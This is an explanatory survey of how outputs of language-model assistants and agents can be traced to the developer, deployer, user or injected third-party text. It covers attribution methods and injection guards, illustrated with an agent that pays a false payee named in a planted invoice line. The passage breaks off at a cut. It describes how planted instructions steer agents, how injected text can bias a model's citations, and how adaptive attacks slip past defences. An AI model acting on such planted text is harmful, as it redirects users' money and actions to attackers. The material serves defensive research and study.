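# Attributing a model's output to the developer, the deployer, the user or injected content

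## Who supplies a model's input, and three meanings of "caused"

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies use these models to build chat assistants, and also agents, which can act by calling other programs, for instance to send an email, edit a file or make a payment. When one of these systems gives dangerous advice or pays the wrong person, someone has to work out where the fault came from. Attribution means tracing an output to the party or parties whose contribution produced it.

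Several parties contribute to almost every output, and few of them can see what the others did. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public set of rules for how OpenAI's models should behave, acknowledges that users may not know what instructions a company has given the assistant they are talking to. That company may never see the web page or email that misled its assistant. Usually, neither the user nor the company trained the model.

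### Four parties and their channels

The developer is the company that trains the model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, which gives the model knowledge and habits that carry over into every later conversation. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should act, describes the company as "the entity that trains and is ultimately responsible for Claude".

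The deployer builds a product on the model and writes its standing instructions, usually in a system message at the start of the conversation. An airline might use one to stop its customer-service assistant from discussing the weather. The user then types a request. Anthropic assigns these labels by a party's role in the conversation, so a lone programmer who writes a system message and then chats with the model is both deployer and user.

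Third parties supply most of the remaining input: web pages, emails, search results, uploaded documents and the output of other programs, known as tool results. Most of this material is harmless, but some is injected content, text that someone planted to steer any model that reads it. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a guide for deployers, separates this case from cases where the user is the adversary. The two kinds of attack may use identical wording but come from different people.

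The origin of saved memory is harder to trace. An agent may read a note it stored in an earlier session, and that note may be based on material that a user or a web page supplied weeks before. The same problem arises when one copy of a model gives work to other copies, because their reports may include text from documents the first copy never opened.

OpenAI uses the word "developer" for the deployer. In its rules, a developer is a customer of its API, the programming interface through which businesses send text to a model. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* defines "developer messages" as instructions from the application developer, while the label "system" belongs to messages that OpenAI adds. OpenAI introduced the "developer" label with its o1 reasoning model. According to a reply in its forum thread *How is Developer Message Better than System Prompt*, o1 automatically converts system messages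 to developer messages, and the older GPT-4o does the reverse. The same instruction can therefore appear under either label, depending on the model.

| Party | Channel | Label in OpenAI's interface | Label at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (trains the model) | Training, and sometimes a message of its own | system | Anthropic |
| Deployer (builds the product) | Standing instructions | developer | operator |
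| User | The request | user | user |
| Third party | Tool results, documents, saved notes | tool, or untrusted text inside another message | conversational input |

The developer's "message of its own" matters for investigations because a deployer's logs can lack part of what the model read, even when the deployer believes they are complete. OpenAI reserves the right to insert system messages into its customers' conversations, and warns that customers may not know that these messages exist or what they contain.

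### From a list of messages to one stream

An application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A formatting rule called the chat template converts the list into that sequence and marks where each message begins or ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, compares two models built on the same base. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template puts instruction markers around each user message, while Zephyr-7B's starts every message with a marker naming its role. Either model performs drastically worse with the wrong markers.

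Role tags are markers that name the speaker. *Inside the Prompt* (2026), by Kenneth Yeung of the security company HiddenLayer, describes how they get their meaning. The tags typically have reserved token numbers outside the range for ordinary text. Software converts the words of each message into tokens before adding the tags, so a user who types the characters of a tag should get ordinary text instead of a real tag. The developer then trains the model on a large body of conversations in this format. Before this training, the model only continues text. When Yeung gave a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the input "Hello!", it tried to complete the passage instead of answering. Only training makes the model treat words after a system tag differently from words after a user tag.

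The template normally ends the stream with a tag that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face warns that without this tag, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. An application can also write the first words of the reply and have the model continue from them. Those words appear under the assistant's tag even though the model did not generate them.

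This is one of several ways a role tag fails to show who wrote a passage. OpenAI lets its customers send "assistant" messages that no model generated, and describes the user role as, in part, a catch-all for data. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a tool's output goes back to Claude in a message with the role "user", and a label on the block within that message identifies it as a tool result. An earlier version of that page noted that other companies' interfaces have a separate role for tools.

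A passage's position in the input doesn't reliably show who supplied it either. In the example in OpenAI's general guide, a deployer's top-level instructions are roughly equivalent to a message placed before the user's. But according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, models from GPT-6.2 onward receive those instructions after the rest of the input. An investigator therefore has to consult the application's own records to find out where a passage came from. Anthropic advises deployers to deliver third-party material only as tool results and to state what it is, for example the body of an email from an unknown sender. This is meant to help the model judge how far to trust the text, but it also helps an investigator reading the log later identify the source.

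### How the model gets from the stream to an output

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then uses an operation called attention to add information from earlier tokens to the current token's vector.

For each token the model computes three further vectors. The query represents what information the token needs, the key summarises what information it offers, and the value holds the information itself, in the description given in the University of Washington's *Language Modeling, Transformers*. The course notes *The Transformer* set out the calculation for the token at position i, looking back at each position j up to and including its own:

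score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

αᵢⱼ = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ≤ᵢ exp(score(i, m))

aᵢ = Σⱼ≤ᵢ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, and d is the length of the key vector. The score is high when a query and a key match. The middle line applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output aᵢ is the weighted average of the earlier values. A full model runs many of these calculations in parallel and stacks them in layers, with other processing in between. After the last layer, another learned matrix converts the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a second softmax turns these scores into probabilities, as the lecture *Transformer Architecture* (2026) shows. The system picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the stream and repeats.

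Two features of this design make attribution difficult. First, by the later layers, the vector at the last position mixes material from the system message, the user's request and any documents, and the architecture reserves no part of that vector for recording who supplied what. Second, training produces the matrices that compute the queries, keys and values, so the developer's contribution affects every step but has no separate place in the stream from which it could be deleted.

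The probabilities also supply the basic unit of measurement. A response R consists of tokens r₁ to rₙ. Given an input C, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated with the input and all the earlier response tokens in view. Since such products quickly become tiny, researchers take logarithms and add:

log p(R | C) = Σₜ log p(rₜ | C, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

If a response has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the response has probability 0.1 and a log-probability of about −2.3. Each extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged, so comparing responses of different lengths means little. The useful comparison is between the log-probabilities of the same response under different inputs. One pass over each input with the response attached gives all the token probabilities, so the model doesn't need to generate the response again.

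Calculating this figure requires access to the model's log-probabilities. OpenAI tells customers moving to GPT-6.2 to remove the settings that request them, which the new models do not support. An outside investigator therefore cannot calculate the figure for those models through the company's interface.

### A payment to the wrong payee

Suppose a company sells a payments assistant. In the system message, the company tells the assistant to pay invoices without asking for confirmation. A user types "pay my bills". The assistant calls a tool that fetches the user's unpaid invoices, and one of them contains planted text naming a different payee. The assistant pays that payee.

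All four parties contributed to this. The developer trained a model that acted on a line in a document, the deployer removed the step at which a person might have noticed, the user asked for payments, and somebody outside the conversation wrote the false name. The model made the payment by writing a message to a tool, and different parts of that message may have different origins. Plausibly, the user's request led the model to make a payment, and the planted line led it to use the false name. The method in *ContextCite* (2024) allows for such differences because it can trace individual statements, as well as whole responses, to passages in the input.

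"Who caused the payment?" runs together three questions.

One meaning is influence, or how much a source changed the probability of the output. *ContextCite* and *AttriBoT* (2024), a paper on computing such measurements more efficiently, both look at how far the log-probability of the response falls when a source is missing. *AttriBoT* calls this perhaps the simplest notion of importance, but notes that there are many others. Influence comes in degrees and does not imply blame. The words "pay my bills" may greatly influence a payment and be entirely innocent.

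Provenance is who supplied the text and through which channel, as shown by records. The assistant's logs might show that the false name arrived in a particular file through the invoice tool, but they would probably not show whether the supplier typed the name or a thief altered the file on its way. A provenance trail goes back only as far as somebody kept records, and it cannot establish that the text had any effect.

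Permission concerns whether a source was entitled to direct the action. Developers have published rules on this, generally some version of an instruction hierarchy in which system messages outrank users and users outrank documents. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formalises the distinction by splitting a system's input into a pair (t, u), where t holds the user's legitimate request and the applicable system instructions, and u holds untrusted content needed for the job. Material in u may inform and even guide the task, but instructions there cannot authorise a departure from t.

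The payments case shows why that line can be hard to draw. Every honest invoice names a payee, and an assistant that refused to take names from invoices could not pay bills. The planted text therefore looks like information the assistant was supposed to use. Gong and colleagues study attacks of this type. In their example, a user wants a public announcement written from planning notes, and an attacker adds a line to the notes. The line might be an instruction to abandon the task and print an unrelated word, or to give the start time as 11 a.m. where the notes give 10 a.m. With the wrong time, the announcement still resembles what the user asked for, but their definitions count it as a violation because the injected line has no authority to redefine the request. By that standard, the planted text was not permitted to set the payee either. The deployer, however, was presumably entitled to skip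 confirmation, even if that was the most careless decision in the case.

Influence and permission can point to different sources even in a trivial task, as a single trial shows. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave models up to five conflicting instructions in one conversation, from the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note. In the trial, each source demanded a different style for naming data fields. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, used the style from the tool result, which a standard hierarchy ranks below both the operator and the user. The researchers had placed every instruction themselves, so the provenance of each was known, and the operator's had the best claim to permission.

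Two investigators could therefore agree on every fact about the payment and still name different causes. There are four main views on how to identify the cause. On the first, the cause is whatever changes the output when removed, so the investigator should remove the planted line, the system message and the request in turn and see what the assistant does. On the second, the investigator can find the answer in the model's internal signals, either its attention weights or its gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input token. On the third, the answer depends on whether the source that directed the payment had the right to do so, regardless of its measured influence. On the fourth, there is no unique way to divide the causation, because the payment needed several contributions at once and any split into shares depends on a rule the investigator has chosen.

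## The view that the cause is whatever changes the output when removed

On this view, the planted line caused the false payment if the money goes to the real supplier when that line is removed and the rest of the input stays the same. People often reason about causes this way, by asking what would have happened otherwise. With most events they can only guess at the answer, but they can run a model again on the same input with one part removed.

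The view is attractive mainly because its claims can be tested and shown to be wrong. If an investigator concludes that a certain email led an assistant to leak a file, anyone with access to the model can remove the email and check whether the assistant still leaks it. *ContextCite* uses this standard to evaluate every attribution method. If a passage led to a response, removing it should change the response substantially.

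A model's citation points to a passage that supports its statement, but the model may not have used that passage, in which case removing it wouldn't change the output. A passage can also cause a statement without supporting it, as when a model misreads a sentence and writes something false. An investigator needs to find the passage that the model misread.

An attacker can also tamper with a model's account of its own sources. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) planted false texts in collections that a model searched to answer questions, then asked GPT-4o to cite the texts behind the wrong answers. Depending on the collection, 77% to 88% of the texts it cited were planted. When each planted text also contained a request not to cite it, the figure fell to between 37% and 55%. A removal test is harder to fool in this way, because removing a text also removes the request it contains.

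The view also suits injected content because a removal test does not depend on how the attack is worded. Many defences look for suspicious wording, which attackers can change. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planted passage that resembled a routine office procedure and got past a detector that usually catches open commands. However an attacker phrases the text, it succeeds only if it changes what the agent does, and a removal test measures that change.

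These tests apply only to material in the input, so the methods below compare the deployer, the user and third parties, and leave out the developer's training.

### Leave-one-out scoring

The basic method removes one source at a time. For a response R, a question Q and a set of sources C, *AttriBoT* defines the score of source sᵢ as:

score(sᵢ) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

The first term is the log-probability of the response given the full input, and the second is its log-probability after the source is removed. Suppose the assistant's message to the payment tool had a probability of 0.5 given the full input. If removing the planted line cuts this to 0.001, the line scores log(0.5 / 0.001), or about 6.2. If removing the deployer's instruction to skip confirmation instead cuts it to 0.1, that instruction scores about 1.6. A source that discouraged the payment, such as a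 fraud warning, would have a negative score.

In both terms, R is the model's original response. If the investigator asked for a new one, it might use different words or pay the bills in a different order, and someone would have to decide whether it counted as the same response. It might also differ by chance. Holding the response fixed avoids both problems and detects effects that a single new run would probably miss, such as a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.6.

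This choice causes a problem when the investigator wants to explain only part of a response. The method leaves the earlier part in the model's context, where it may already contain the information in question. In an example from *ContextCite*, a response gives a man's year of birth and then his age. The document that supplied the year may get no credit for the age, because the model can work out the age from its own previous sentence. The same could happen with an agent that writes "I will pay this supplier" before calling the payment tool. If the investigator scores only the call and leaves the written plan in place, the planted line may seem to have had little effect.

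Leave-one-out scoring needs one pass through the model for the full input and another for each source. The Wikipedia articles in one of the ContextCite datasets average 166 sentences, so scoring every sentence in a typical article would take 167 passes. *AttriBoT* reduces the work in several ways:

- **Reusing calculations.** Each token draws only on the tokens before it, so everything before the removed source stays the same. Storing those results saves about half the computation and leaves the scores unchanged.
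- **Scoring large blocks first.** The method removes whole paragraphs, keeps those with the highest scores, and then tests the sentences inside them. In the researchers' tests, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
- **Using a smaller model.** A small model from the same family reads the large model's response and supplies its own probabilities. The large model can then rescore the sources that look most important.

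Together, these steps made scoring more than 300 times faster for models with about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training). Scoring a response could then take about a thirtieth of the time it took to generate. The tests had models answer questions using documents, a task where usually only a few sources matter.

In a newer method, the number of model runs doesn't depend on the length of the input. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give every token a suppression level from 0 (fully active) to 1 (fully suppressed). Their algorithm calculates how the response's log-probability would change if all the levels moved together in random directions, and uses the results to estimate the effect of removing each token on its own. It then directly tests the few tokens whose estimates look least reliable. For an error of about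 ε, the number of runs grows in proportion to √log(1/ε) / ε, although each run takes more computation than an ordinary pass. The researchers also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee depends on a condition called stability, which roughly means that complicated joint effects among many tokens fade quickly. Liaw and colleagues found a pattern consistent with stability in Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a small retrieval task. Both the model and the task are much smaller than in a case where a frontier model works through a long email archive.

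### Estimating scores from random deletions

Leave-one-out scoring removes one source at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when two are missing together. ContextCite removes many sources at once, then estimates which ones affected the output.

The method first divides the input into d sources, usually sentences. It then makes a number of altered inputs, each of which keeps or drops every sentence with equal chance. A list of ones and zeros, v, records which sentences stayed. For each altered input the model calculates f(v), the probability of the original response. The method converts this to log(f / (1 − f)), because a probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1 and a sum of separate effects easily could. Finally, it fits a simple formula to the results:

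predicted value = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Each weight w estimates how much including one sentence raises the converted probability, and these weights are the attribution scores. Statisticians call the formula a surrogate model because it stands in for the language model in predicting the effect of another deletion. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most weights to exactly zero.

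In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. The method needed only 32 altered inputs because only two sentences mattered much. Ordinary regression would have needed at least one altered input per sentence, since it estimates a weight for each. Removing both important sentences had roughly the same effect as the two separate removals added together, so a simple sum described the model's behaviour well. In general, the number of altered inputs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, and only slowly with the total number of sentences.

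The researchers compared ContextCite with other methods on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering news summaries and question answering. With 32 altered inputs, it matched or beat leave-one-out scoring at finding the sentences whose removal hurt the response most. It also predicted the effects of further random deletions well. An investigator can check its predictions for a single incident by setting aside a few altered inputs and testing whether the formula predicts their effects. If it doesn't, the scores deserve little trust. The researchers expect the formula to fail when many sources contain the same information, because the response would then change only if all of them were removed.

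ContextCite also ranked planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, though two of the test sets were small, one with 20 handwritten cases and the other with 22 computer-generated ones. In one miss, the planted text only added a false detail to an otherwise normal answer, so the original sentences still explained most of the response. In another, the model refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and the method ranked a sentence about a protester's self-immolation above the planted text. The researchers then found that the model refused to discuss this topic even without the planted text, so the method had identified a real cause that the test's designers had not intended.

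That case also shows a problem with how researchers usually grade these methods. They count the text they planted as the right answer, but that text may not have caused the output, even when the output is the one the attacker wanted.

### Searching long inputs for planted text

When an input is many thousands of words long, even ContextCite may need hundreds of altered versions of it. Wang and colleagues designed TracLLM for such long inputs. It searches large sections of the input first, then narrows the search to smaller parts within them.

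Suppose an input has 200 passages and the investigator wants the five that contributed most. TracLLM keeps halving the input until it has more than five groups, which here gives eight groups of 25. It scores each group, keeps the best five and splits each of them in two. It scores the ten smaller groups, again keeps the best five, and repeats until every remaining group is a single passage. It never has to score more than ten groups in a round.

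TracLLM's scoring step combines three methods. The first is leave-one-out scoring, and the second tests each group with nothing else in the input. The third estimates Shapley values, which average a source's contribution over the different orders in which the sources are added. TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of these contributions. A clue that completes a chain of reasoning has a large effect if the rest of the chain is already there but almost none if it comes first, so averaging in the low figures would hide its importance. TracLLM then gives each passage the highest of its three scores.

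In the main test of injected instructions, the researchers inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in a long document. The documents averaged between about 10,000 and 18,000 words, and Llama-3.1-8B processed them. Each method selected five passages. Precision is the share of those passages that contained planted text, and recall is the share of all passages with planted text that the method selected. The table shows results for one of three datasets.

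| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| Shapley estimate | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| ContextCite, with 500 altered inputs | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |

Recall stayed below 1 partly because some of the five instructions ran across two passages, so there were more than five passages to find. Leave-one-out scoring did badly because removing one copy left four others that had the same effect, which is a fundamental problem according to the fourth view.

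The fastest accurate method tested each passage alone and took about a hundredth of TracLLM's time. It worked because each copy of the instruction could mislead the model on its own. Wang and colleagues then planted pairs of texts that misled the model only in combination. Testing passages alone found 14% of these texts, while TracLLM found 95%. An investigator who doesn't yet know how an attack worked therefore has a reason to use the slower search.

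TracLLM always returns as many passages as the investigator requests, whether or not that many were involved. When researchers planted a single instruction and requested five passages, recall was 0.93 but precision was only 0.24. The search nearly always found the planted instruction, but it also returned about three uninvolved passages for each correct one, so its output is best treated as a list of candidates.

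A second test is to remove the suspected passages and see whether the attack still works. With three planted instructions per document, attacks succeeded in 77% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset. After the researchers deleted the five passages that TracLLM had identified, the rate was between 0% and 3%. The result was less clear for false facts planted in a searchable collection. On one dataset the rate of wrong answers fell from 39% to 16%, but some of the remaining wrong answers were not due to the planted texts, since the model gave the same wrong answers 9% of the time with no attack.

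Wang and colleagues also adapted the search for models such as GPT-4o, whose probabilities an outsider may not be able to get. In this version, the model writes a new response to each reduced input, and the software measures how closely the new wording matches the original response. The pairs experiment used this version with GPT-4o-mini. It lacks the advantages of a fixed response, but an outside investigator may have no alternative.

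### Comparing the user's request with outside text

The methods so far explain a response after the model has produced it, but a guard for an agent has to reach a conclusion before the agent acts. In *CausalArmor*, Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) built such a guard from leave-one-out scoring. The guard runs only when the agent proposes a privileged action, meaning one with serious or irreversible effects, such as sending a message or changing a file.

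The guard separates the input into the user's request U, the trusted material such as the system message, and a set of untrusted spans. Each span S is the output of one tool, for example a web page or a file. For the proposed action Y, the guard calculates the same score for the request and for every span:

Δ(X) = [log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)] / |Y|

X is the request or one of the spans, C is the whole input, and |Y| is the number of tokens in the action, including the reasoning the agent wrote for it. Dividing the fall in log-probability by |Y| matters because long actions would otherwise tend to get larger scores simply for containing more tokens. A total fall of 6 is 0.6 per token for a ten-token action and 0.1 per token for a sixty-token action.

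The guard flags a span if:

Δ(S) > Δ(U) − τ

The margin τ sets how cautious the guard is. When τ is zero, the guard flags a span that influenced the action more than the user's request did. When τ is positive, the guard also flags spans that come close. If the request scores 0.6 and a web page scores 0.5, a margin of 0.2 is enough to flag the page. Dividing by length matters only when the margin is not zero, because otherwise it shrinks both sides of the comparison by the same factor.

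The comparison rests on a pattern that Kim and colleagues observed on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. In normal use, the user's request had the greatest influence on privileged actions. In successful attacks, the request's influence often fell almost to zero, while the influence of one span of outside text rose sharply. A low score for the request does not trigger the guard by itself, because a merely confused agent may also lose track of what the user wanted.

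A separate, smaller model does the scoring because companies that sell access to large models often don't provide the necessary probabilities, and running a large model repeatedly would be slow. Kim and colleagues used Gemma-3-12B, an open model that can process the full input and all the reduced versions in one batch. They also tested scoring models of several sizes with Gemini-3-Pro as the agent. Those with more than 8 billion parameters detected most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion detected nearly all of them.

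When the guard flags a span, another model rewrites it to remove instructions and keep the facts. The guard also blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the span, and the agent then chooses its action again. The blanking is necessary because the agent may already have accepted a false claim in that reasoning and may act on it after the original text is gone. Without the blanking, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

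The table compares undefended agents with guarded ones at a margin of zero. The AgentDojo attack figures are for that benchmark's standard attack. In DoomArena, the other benchmark, a second model acts as the attacker in a simulated shop. It reads the conversation and changes the product database based on what it reads.

| Benchmark and agent | Attack success | Normal tasks completed | Time on normal tasks |
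|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 32.5% → 0.6% | 53.6% → 56.3% | 1.30 times |
| AgentDojo, Claude-4-Sonnet | 2.3% → 0.0% | 89.4% → 82.5% | 1.27 times |
| AgentDojo, Gemini-3-Pro | 5.1% → 0.1% | 92.8% → 86.6% | 1.22 times |
| DoomArena, Gemini-3-Pro | 88.9% → 3.7% | 73.6% → 71.0% | 1.38 times |

These results are impressive for a defence, but they are weaker evidence about attribution because the figures measure the whole system. An attack can fail because the guard found the right span, or because it flagged several spans and the rewriting model cleaned them all. The two stronger agents' completion rates on normal tasks also fell by six or seven percentage points with the guard in place. Those tasks contained no attacks, so at least some of the drop may come from the guard wrongly flagging legitimate text. A matched audit of similar guardrails, discussed under the permission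 view, examines that problem directly.

These scores have two further limits as explanations of a real incident. First, the probabilities come from Gemma, so they measure how much a span would have influenced Gemma towards an action that Gemini chose. The benchmark results suggest that the two models usually agree, but they may not agree on the one disputed payment that an investigator is examining. Second, the guard never removes the system message, because it treats that message as trusted. In the payments case, it could compare the user's request with the invoice, but it would not score the deployer's decision to skip confirmation.

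Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might spread influence over several spans so that none stands out. They argue that this is hard to do in ordinary language, because one passage usually has to turn the accumulated background into an instruction to act. The TracLLM results suggest that repetition may be a greater danger than splitting. If an attack needs two different passages, removing either one stops it, so both get high scores. But if several passages are each enough on their own, the attack still works when any one is removed, so none gets a high score.

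### Re-running the agent with weakened text

Removing a whole tool result also removes facts that the agent needs for legitimate work. AttriGuard, designed by He and colleagues, is meant to keep those facts and weaken only the text's force as instructions. The guard attributes an action to the user's request if the agent would still take it after reading the weakened version. Otherwise, it attributes the action to the outside text and blocks it.

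The definition behind the guard resembles the leave-one-out formula:

control effect of outside text on an action = log p(action | original text) − log p(action | weakened text)

AttriGuard doesn't calculate this quantity because it has to work with models that don't provide probabilities. Instead, it runs the agent again and checks whether the action recurs.

Another model first rewrites the outside text. At the mildest setting, it turns anything that looks like computer code or a form into plain sentences. The next setting also changes direct address to the third person, so an order to send a report becomes a remark that the text recommends sending it. The strongest setting also removes persuasive reasons, so a claim that a payment is necessary for the task becomes a statement that, according to the text, the payment is relevant to the task.

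The second run copies the agent's earlier actions exactly, so only the outside text changes. If the agent started again from the beginning, it might take a different but harmless route, and after several steps the two runs could differ for reasons unrelated to that text. For an investigator working from the log of an unguarded agent, fixing the history has a drawback similar to that of fixing the response. If an attacker had already steered an earlier step, the second run would start with that step in place. Replaying whole runs raises separate questions of reliability, which come up later.

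Next, the guard compares the proposed action with the actions from the second run. The action fails if the second run never calls the same tool. It passes if the tool and all the details match, apart from formatting. If the tool matches but the details differ, another model checks both versions against the user's request and judges whether the proposed action still fits the request. The guard allows some differences because an agent may word an email slightly differently each time. In tests with GPT-4.1-mini, requiring exact matches lowered the share of normal tasks completed from 70.6% to 64.7%.

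On AgentDojo, He and colleagues tried four fixed attack templates against four agent models, and none succeeded. A fixed template is a fairly easy test because a developer may have trained its model to resist well-known wording. The researchers therefore gave an automated attacker a description of the defence and let it revise its text up to 200 times for each of 61 tasks. They used the strongest level of rewriting. The percentages are the share of tasks in which the attack eventually succeeded.

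| Defence on Gemini 2.5 | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor (a model removes suspicious instructions) | 0.0% | 29.5% |
| PIGuard (a trained detector) | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| MELON (compares runs with and without the user's request) | 0.0% | 82.0% |
| AttriGuard | 0.0% | 6.6% |

The last figure is four tasks out of 61, and it did not rise when the attacker had 500 attempts. On Llama 3.3 the rate was 9.8%, against 24.6% to 55.7% for the other defences. MELON also compares two runs of the agent, so its result indicates that a counterfactual test is not automatically secure, and that much depends on what the test changes.

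All the successful attacks on AttriGuard had the same form. The attacker wanted the agent to visit a particular website, which could pass as a reasonable step in the user's task. The planted text only had to suggest mildly that more information was available there, and the suggestion survived the rewriting because it contained no command to weaken. The agent would probably not have visited the site without the suggestion, so the removal view would attribute the visit to the planted text. AttriGuard's weakening test instead classified the visit as supported by the user.

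With Llama 3.3, running the agent twice roughly doubled the tokens it processed and roughly tripled the time tasks took. With Gemini 2.5, the token count hardly rose, mainly because the undefended agent was already using extra tokens on the attacker's tasks.

He and colleagues exclude two kinds of case from their claims. One is an attack that affects only the agent's text, such as by biasing a review, because the guard examines only tool calls. The other is a task that the user has handed over completely to outside content. If someone tells an agent to do everything on a to-do list, an attacker who can edit the list only has to add an item. The researchers removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases for these reasons, so the 0% applies to the other 882.

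The payments case is close to the second exclusion. A user who says "pay my bills" has arguably let the invoices determine who gets paid. If the planted line is a plain statement of who should receive the money, rewriting it would leave the false name in place. The agent would propose the same payment in the second run, and AttriGuard would allow it.

### Does deletion distort the result?

One objection to removal tests is that they give the model text nobody would have written. *ContextCite* describes a text that mentions John, then Charlie, and then says where "he" sometimes travels. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John, so the deletion removes one fact and changes another, and the score mixes the two effects. With agents, the altered input can be even less realistic. Removing the user's request leaves an assistant working for nobody, and its behaviour may then reveal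 little about why it acted as it did in the original conversation.

The objection has some force, but the evidence limits how far it applies. If gaps in the text were enough to disturb a model, removing almost any sentence would change its response. In the ContextCite experiments, most sentences could be removed without changing the probability of a statement by even a factor of two. Deleting the passages that TracLLM had identified reduced attack success to nearly the level seen with no attack. These tests removed sentences and short passages from long documents, so they are weaker evidence about removing a user's entire request or the only document in a conversation.

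Instead of deleting a source, an investigator can replace it with a neutral placeholder or an honest version of the same document, which keeps the conversation's normal structure. But the replacement has its own effects. For instance, if a placeholder marks a file as unavailable, the agent may stop and ask for help, and the score would then partly measure its reaction to a missing file.

Weakening keeps more of the original, but it requires a decision about what to weaken. AttriGuard weakens commands, and its results depended on how much it weakened them. In tests with GPT-4.1-mini, the mildest rewriting let 12.2% of attacks through and the next level let through none. The rewriting also damages useful information. The agent completed 61.8% of normal tasks when it worked only from the rewritten text, compared with 70.6% when it worked from the original and used the rewritten text only as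 a check. Liaw and colleagues weaken sources inside the model by gradually reducing how much other tokens can attend to them. They note that researchers have not agreed on how to do this, and that some methods would break the stability condition on which their guarantee depends.

No single choice is correct for every investigation, because each change answers a different question. The payments case shows how far the answers can differ:

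| Change to the input | Question it answers | Likely result in the payments case |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole invoice | Would the payment have happened without this document? | No payment, because there is no bill to pay |
| Delete the planted line | Would it have happened without these words? | Payment to the real supplier, if the invoice still names one |
| Replace the false name with the true one | Would it have happened if the document had been honest? | Payment to the real supplier |
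| Weaken the planted line | Would it have happened if the line had informed the agent without commanding it? | Possibly still a payment to the false payee |

Deleting the whole invoice would give it a high score even if it were honest, so a high score isn't evidence of an attack. The second and third changes isolate the false name, but the investigator must already have found the planted line to make them. A sensible first step is therefore a search such as TracLLM's, followed by a carefully chosen replacement. The last change can clear the planted line of blame if the line only supplied a name that the agent was looking for.

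## The view that the cause can be read from attention and gradients

A removal test runs the model on a different input from the one it originally read, while an investigator who reads the model's internal signals can study the original run. In the payments case, the model computed attention weights as it wrote the false payee's name. If the heads that supplied the name gave most of their attention weight to the planted line, that looks like direct evidence of where the name came from.

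These signals also take little compute to obtain. The model computes attention weights whenever it generates text, so reading them needs no further runs. Gradients need one backward pass, which works back from the output to the input and covers every token at once. ContextCite, by contrast, typically needs at least 32 runs for each response.

The drawback is that companies selling closed models don't reveal attention weights or gradients, so only the developer can read them. Everyone else has to work with open models.

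### Learning how far to trust each attention head

A language model has many attention heads, which do different jobs. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example. Given a report on an American football game, the small model Phi-3.5-mini wrote that a kicker had made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head gave high weights to those three numbers in the report, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated passages. Averaging over all the heads mixes the useful ones with those that don't help.

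Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient:

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ · Aₕ(s)

Aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gave to source s, averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficient θₕ reflects how well that head's attention predicts the effect of removing text.

To find the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 training examples and made 32 altered versions of each input, dropping each token with a probability of one half. They recorded how likely the original response was under each version, then chose the coefficients whose predictions correlated best with those results. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. After that, AT2 can score a new response without dropping any tokens. Scoring took less than half the time of a single run, even when the software had to recalculate the attention weights.

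Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures of quality, which recur throughout this literature:

- **Top-k drop** is the fall in the response's log-probability after the researcher removes the k highest-scoring sources together. A larger drop is better.
- **The linear datamodeling score** checks the scores of all the sources. The researcher makes many random deletions, predicts each result by adding up the scores of the sources that remain, and calculates the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities.

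On both measures, AT2 roughly matched ContextCite's approach, which fits a new formula to a new set of deletions for every response. AT2 consistently beat gradients and a plain average of attention, which did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

### Tracing planted text with AttnTrace

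Several TracLLM researchers later built a faster method that uses attention weights. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) starts from a plain average, which scores a passage by the mean attention from the response's tokens to the passage's tokens across all heads and layers. The paper identifies two reasons why this average fails.

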